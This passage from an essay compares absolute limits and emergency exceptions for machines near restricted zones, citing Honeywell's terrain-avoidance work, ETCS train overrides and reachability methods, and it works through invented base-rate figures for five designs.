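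Rokhsaz and colleagues tested a similar idea on a simulated light aircraft, with and without crosswinds. Their controller kept the aircraft out of restricted zones while leaving the pilot some control. The result supports the basic idea, but only in simulation.

Honeywell came closer to a working product with a new version of its terrain-warning system that would also steer the aircraft away if the pilot did not respond. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that the autopilot would wait five seconds and then make a gentle manoeuvre, equivalent to a 30-degree banked turn. The system's database could include restricted airspace as well as mountains. In a test on an Airbus A319, a pilot flew towards a mountain three times and ignored the warnings, and the system steered the aircraft clear.

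*When Aircraft Take Over* (Jensen, 2003) reports that Honeywell considered certifying a version of its system with an override first and a "hardened" version without one later. Airbus and Boeing both insisted that pilots must remain in control. Certification was another obstacle, because software that takes over the aircraft had to meet the strictest standard, Level A, while the warning system needed only Level C. *Honeywell talking to Airbus and Boeing about fitting device* (Trimble) reports that the cost made airlines unlikely to fit the system to existing aircraft.

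Honeywell and Airbus eventually dropped their project. After a Germanwings co-pilot flew an Airbus into the French Alps in March 2015, killing all 150 people on board, some experts again called for such a system. Honeywell replied that it would revive the work only if regulators or airlines asked.

The Daily Beast's *We Can Build a Hijack-Proof Airplane But Should We?* (2015) gives several reasons why nobody had adopted the system. Airlines feared legal liability, and pilots disliked losing command. Also, if the pilot wanted to crash, steering away from a mountain would not be enough. The autopilot would have to keep control until the plane landed, and a determined pilot might disconnect it first.

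An automatic system in the F-16 takes over if the plane is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not respond, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. Newsweek (2015) reports that it saved a pilot over Syria in November 2014. A limit like this is easier to accept than a no-fly zone, because a pilot almost never has a good reason to fly into a mountain. Mark Skoog, NASA's chief researcher on the system, told Newsweek that the need to prevent tampering on board would slow its adoption by airlines.

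### Arguments for strictness on other machines

An absolute limit lets other people plan around it. If autonomous patrol boats never enter a divers' area, the divers can work without watching for them. If the boats may enter for rescues, the divers also need a lookout or an alarm. The benefit is smaller if crewed boats sometimes stray into the area, because the divers then need a lookout anyway. A strict limit can also make a machine less useful to people outside the zone, who may be relying on it for help.

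Strict limits are also easier to verify. A tester only has to check whether the machine ever crosses the line. If an exception depends on five yes-or-no conditions, the tester has to consider 32 combinations, and the machine can evaluate any of the conditions incorrectly.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (Mballo, Donggun Lee and Tomlin, 2025) shows that a limited exception can still have a mathematical guarantee. The method calculates in advance all the states from which an aircraft can reach its target, even in the worst wind the designers allow for. The aircraft must always obey its hard limits, but it may break a soft limit for a total of up to *Q* seconds, provided it is back within that limit when it reaches the target. If *Q* is zero, the soft limit is equivalent to a strict one.

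The exception makes the calculation much larger because the software must also track how much of the time budget remains. If the software divides each variable into 100 values, adding this one multiplies the number of combinations by 100. In return, the method can find safe routes where a strict limit would leave few or none. Mballo and colleagues demonstrated it on a simulated aircraft making an emergency descent after losing its engines. They were thinking of limits such as battery temperature and passenger comfort, so applying the method to a geofence would extend their work.

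An absolute limit also leaves nothing to gain from faking an emergency. But attackers may target the map or the position signal instead, and if an attack succeeds, the crew cannot override the limit. John Barton, an airline pilot, told CNN that hackers might learn to exploit software that took control from the crew. An absolute limit therefore needs better protection for its data than one that a competent person can override.

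### How many exceptions would be mistakes?

Even an accurate detector can make mostly wrong exceptions if real emergencies are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that machines approach a boundary 100,000 times, and that only 10 of these approaches are emergencies that justify crossing. A detector recognises 90% of the real emergencies and wrongly reports an emergency in 1% of the other cases:

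- 10 × 0.90 = 9 justified crossings
- 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 unjustified crossings

More than 99% of the crossings are mistakes. An absolute limit would prevent all of them but would also miss all 10 emergencies.

The exception does more good than harm if a justified crossing prevents more than about 111 times (1,000/9) as much harm as an unjustified one causes. For instance, if a justified crossing saves a life, the exception is worthwhile as long as there is fewer than one death per 111 unjustified crossings.

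Now add a second, independent check, which approves 95% of the real emergencies that reach it and 5% of the false ones:

- 9 × 0.95 ≈ 8.6 justified crossings
- 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 unjustified crossings

With the second check, the break-even ratio falls to about 5.8. The check blocks 950 unjustified crossings and only 0.45 justified ones on average, so the check is worth having unless *R* exceeds about 2,100. To get the same result without it, the first detector's error rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.05%.

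Engineers can sometimes make unwanted warnings much rarer. By Bateman's figures, those from Honeywell's terrain system fell from 3.1 per 1,000 flights in 1996 to 0.03 in 2003, with the latest software and satellite navigation. A detector for emergencies will probably improve more slowly, because it can't use a map to find a person in the water as a terrain system can to locate mountains, which don't move.

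The results also depend heavily on how common emergencies are. If 1,000 of the 100,000 approaches were genuine emergencies, the first detector alone would permit 900 justified crossings and 990 unjustified ones, and the break-even ratio would be only 1.1. Emergencies may be this common for a lifeboat, but almost certainly not for a delivery drone near an airport.

### When both checks make the same mistake

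The second check reduces the errors so much only because it is independent of the first. Suppose a boat uses an ordinary camera and a thermal camera to look for swimmers. A seal has a round head and a warm body, so it may look like a swimmer on both.

Let *s* be the share of the first detector's false alarms that are certain to fool the second check for the same reason. The second check still catches 95% of the others, so the number of unjustified crossings is

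1,000 × (*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*))

| Share of false alarms that fool both checks | Unjustified crossings | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 5.8 |
| 10% | 145 | 17 |
| 50% | 525 | 61 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 117 |

In the last row, the two checks together are slightly worse than the first alone, because the second still rejects a few real emergencies but no longer catches any false ones. A distress call or a report from another boat would be a better second check than another camera, because a seal can't trigger it.

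People who fake emergencies cause the most dangerous correlation, because they can prepare for both checks. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 approaches involve a faked emergency, and that fakes pass the checks as often as real emergencies do. About 855 of the fakes then pass both checks, along with 50 ordinary false alarms, and the break-even ratio rises from 5.8 to about 106.

Lee's argument is strongest here because a single attack can matter more than hundreds of false alarms. The attacks on New York in 2001 killed about 1,400 people per aircraft. Suppose each justified crossing saves 155 people, the number aboard Flight 1549, and every unjustified crossing is harmless except for one attack that kills 1,400. The first detector alone would save 9 × 155 = 1,395 people but let the attack through, so the benefit and the harm would be almost equal. Adding the second check would block 950 harmless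 crossings, but it would also block a few real emergencies, reducing the number of people saved to 1,325, and it would not stop an attacker who had prepared for it.

These assumptions favour the exception. They suppose that everyone on board would die without it and that the emergency landing kills nobody on the ground, neither of which is likely on Fifth Avenue.

### A narrow exception on the railways

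Designers can reduce the harm from each wrong exception instead of reducing the number of wrong exceptions. European railways do this with the European Train Control System (ETCS), which brakes a train that passes the point where it must stop. Without an exception, a train might wait there indefinitely if, for example, a signal fails.

The European Railway Agency's *Authorising the passing of an EOA (OVR)* sets out an exception that lets a train pass its stopping point. The driver must have an order from the signaller, check the speed limit and then press an override button, which works only if the train is moving slowly enough. The override ends when the train passes the stopping point, or after a set time or distance.

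Each country sets these limits. DB InfraGO, which runs Germany's railway network, uses 40 kilometres per hour, 400 metres and 255 seconds for most of the cases in its table. At the speed limit, a train covers 400 metres in 36 seconds, so the time limit matters only if the train averages less than 5.6 kilometres per hour. A train at 40 kilometres per hour has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 160, and it can stop in a much shorter distance.

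The signaller's order is not a technical condition for using the button, so a driver who ignored the procedure could apparently use the override without the order. The limits on speed, time and distance would still apply. Keeping such limits during an override would be useful in other machines too, because one mistake or one dishonest person then doesn't remove all the protection.

A similar exception might let the patrol boat go up to 200 metres into the divers' area, at up to 2 metres per second, for up to two minutes. At that speed, a lookout or a diver at the surface would have more time to react. But the 180-metre crossing in the earlier log entry would take 90 seconds instead of 36, so a person in the water might wait almost a minute longer for the boat.

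### Five designs compared

The table applies the invented figures to five designs. It assumes that:

- A warning stops 95% of the unjustified crossings and none of the justified ones.
- Pre-approved exceptions rely on the first detector alone.
- A person who approves exceptions acts as the independent second check and always answers in time.
- The narrow exception uses the first detector alone, and its limits cut the harm from an unjustified crossing to a tenth. Two of the nine emergencies need a deeper or faster crossing than it allows.

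The last three columns show total benefit minus total harm for different values of *R*. A value of 1 equals the harm from one ordinary unjustified crossing.

| Design | Justified crossings | Unjustified crossings | Break-even ratio | *R* = 3 | *R* = 200 | *R* = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning only | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | −4,970 | −3,000 | 195,000 |
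| Pre-approved exceptions | 9 | 1,000 | 111 | −973 | 800 | 179,000 |
| Human approval | 8.6 | 50 | 5.8 | −24 | 1,660 | 170,950 |
| Narrow exception | 7 | 1,000, at a tenth of the harm | 14 | −79 | 1,300 | 139,900 |

At a ratio of 3, the absolute limit is the best of the five. It suits a boundary where a wrong crossing could be catastrophic, or where complying with the limit does little harm. A delivery drone with nobody on board can usually land or turn back, so an airport has little reason to allow it an exception.

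At 20,000, a warning is the best option, because even a rare rescue outweighs thousands of needless crossings. A value that high is plausible if the crossings are nearly harmless, such as a boat entering a quiet nature reserve, and a competent person is in control. It is harder to defend near an airport, where one careless pilot can hit an airliner. DJI chose warnings near airports too, partly for reasons unrelated to this calculation.

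Human approval does best at 200, provided the person answers in time. If half the requests, genuine or not, expire before the person answers, the benefit falls from 1,660 to 830 and the narrow exception does better. The approver also needs information that the machine lacks, because someone who sees only the machine's camera image may repeat its mistake. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) argues that remote helpers should have defined powers and that regulators should know how quickly a company can withdraw them.

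When there is no time to ask, the choice is between a pre-approved exception and a narrow one, and on these figures the narrow one is better up to a ratio of about 450. Above that, the two emergencies it misses outweigh the harm it prevents. Designers must also be able to describe and test beforehand the situations that a pre-approved exception covers. Tsipursky wants manufacturers to identify the conditions in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions, and to show what their cars do in each.

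A narrow exception to a limit works only if the harm grows with how far past the limit the vehicle goes, how fast it travels there or how long it stays. Such an exception suits a wide buffer around a danger, where the first few metres are usually empty, but it would be useless at the edge of a quay, where a car that goes 1 metre too far falls into the water.

Designers can also combine a narrow exception with human approval. With the same figures, this permits about 6.7 justified crossings, and the 50 unjustified ones do as much harm as five ordinary ones. The break-even ratio falls to 0.75, so the combination is better than an absolute limit even at a ratio of 3, and better than human approval alone up to a ratio of about 24. The combination would not have helped Soft Walls, because a ten-second limit on entering the zone would not make an airliner much less dangerous to a skyscraper.
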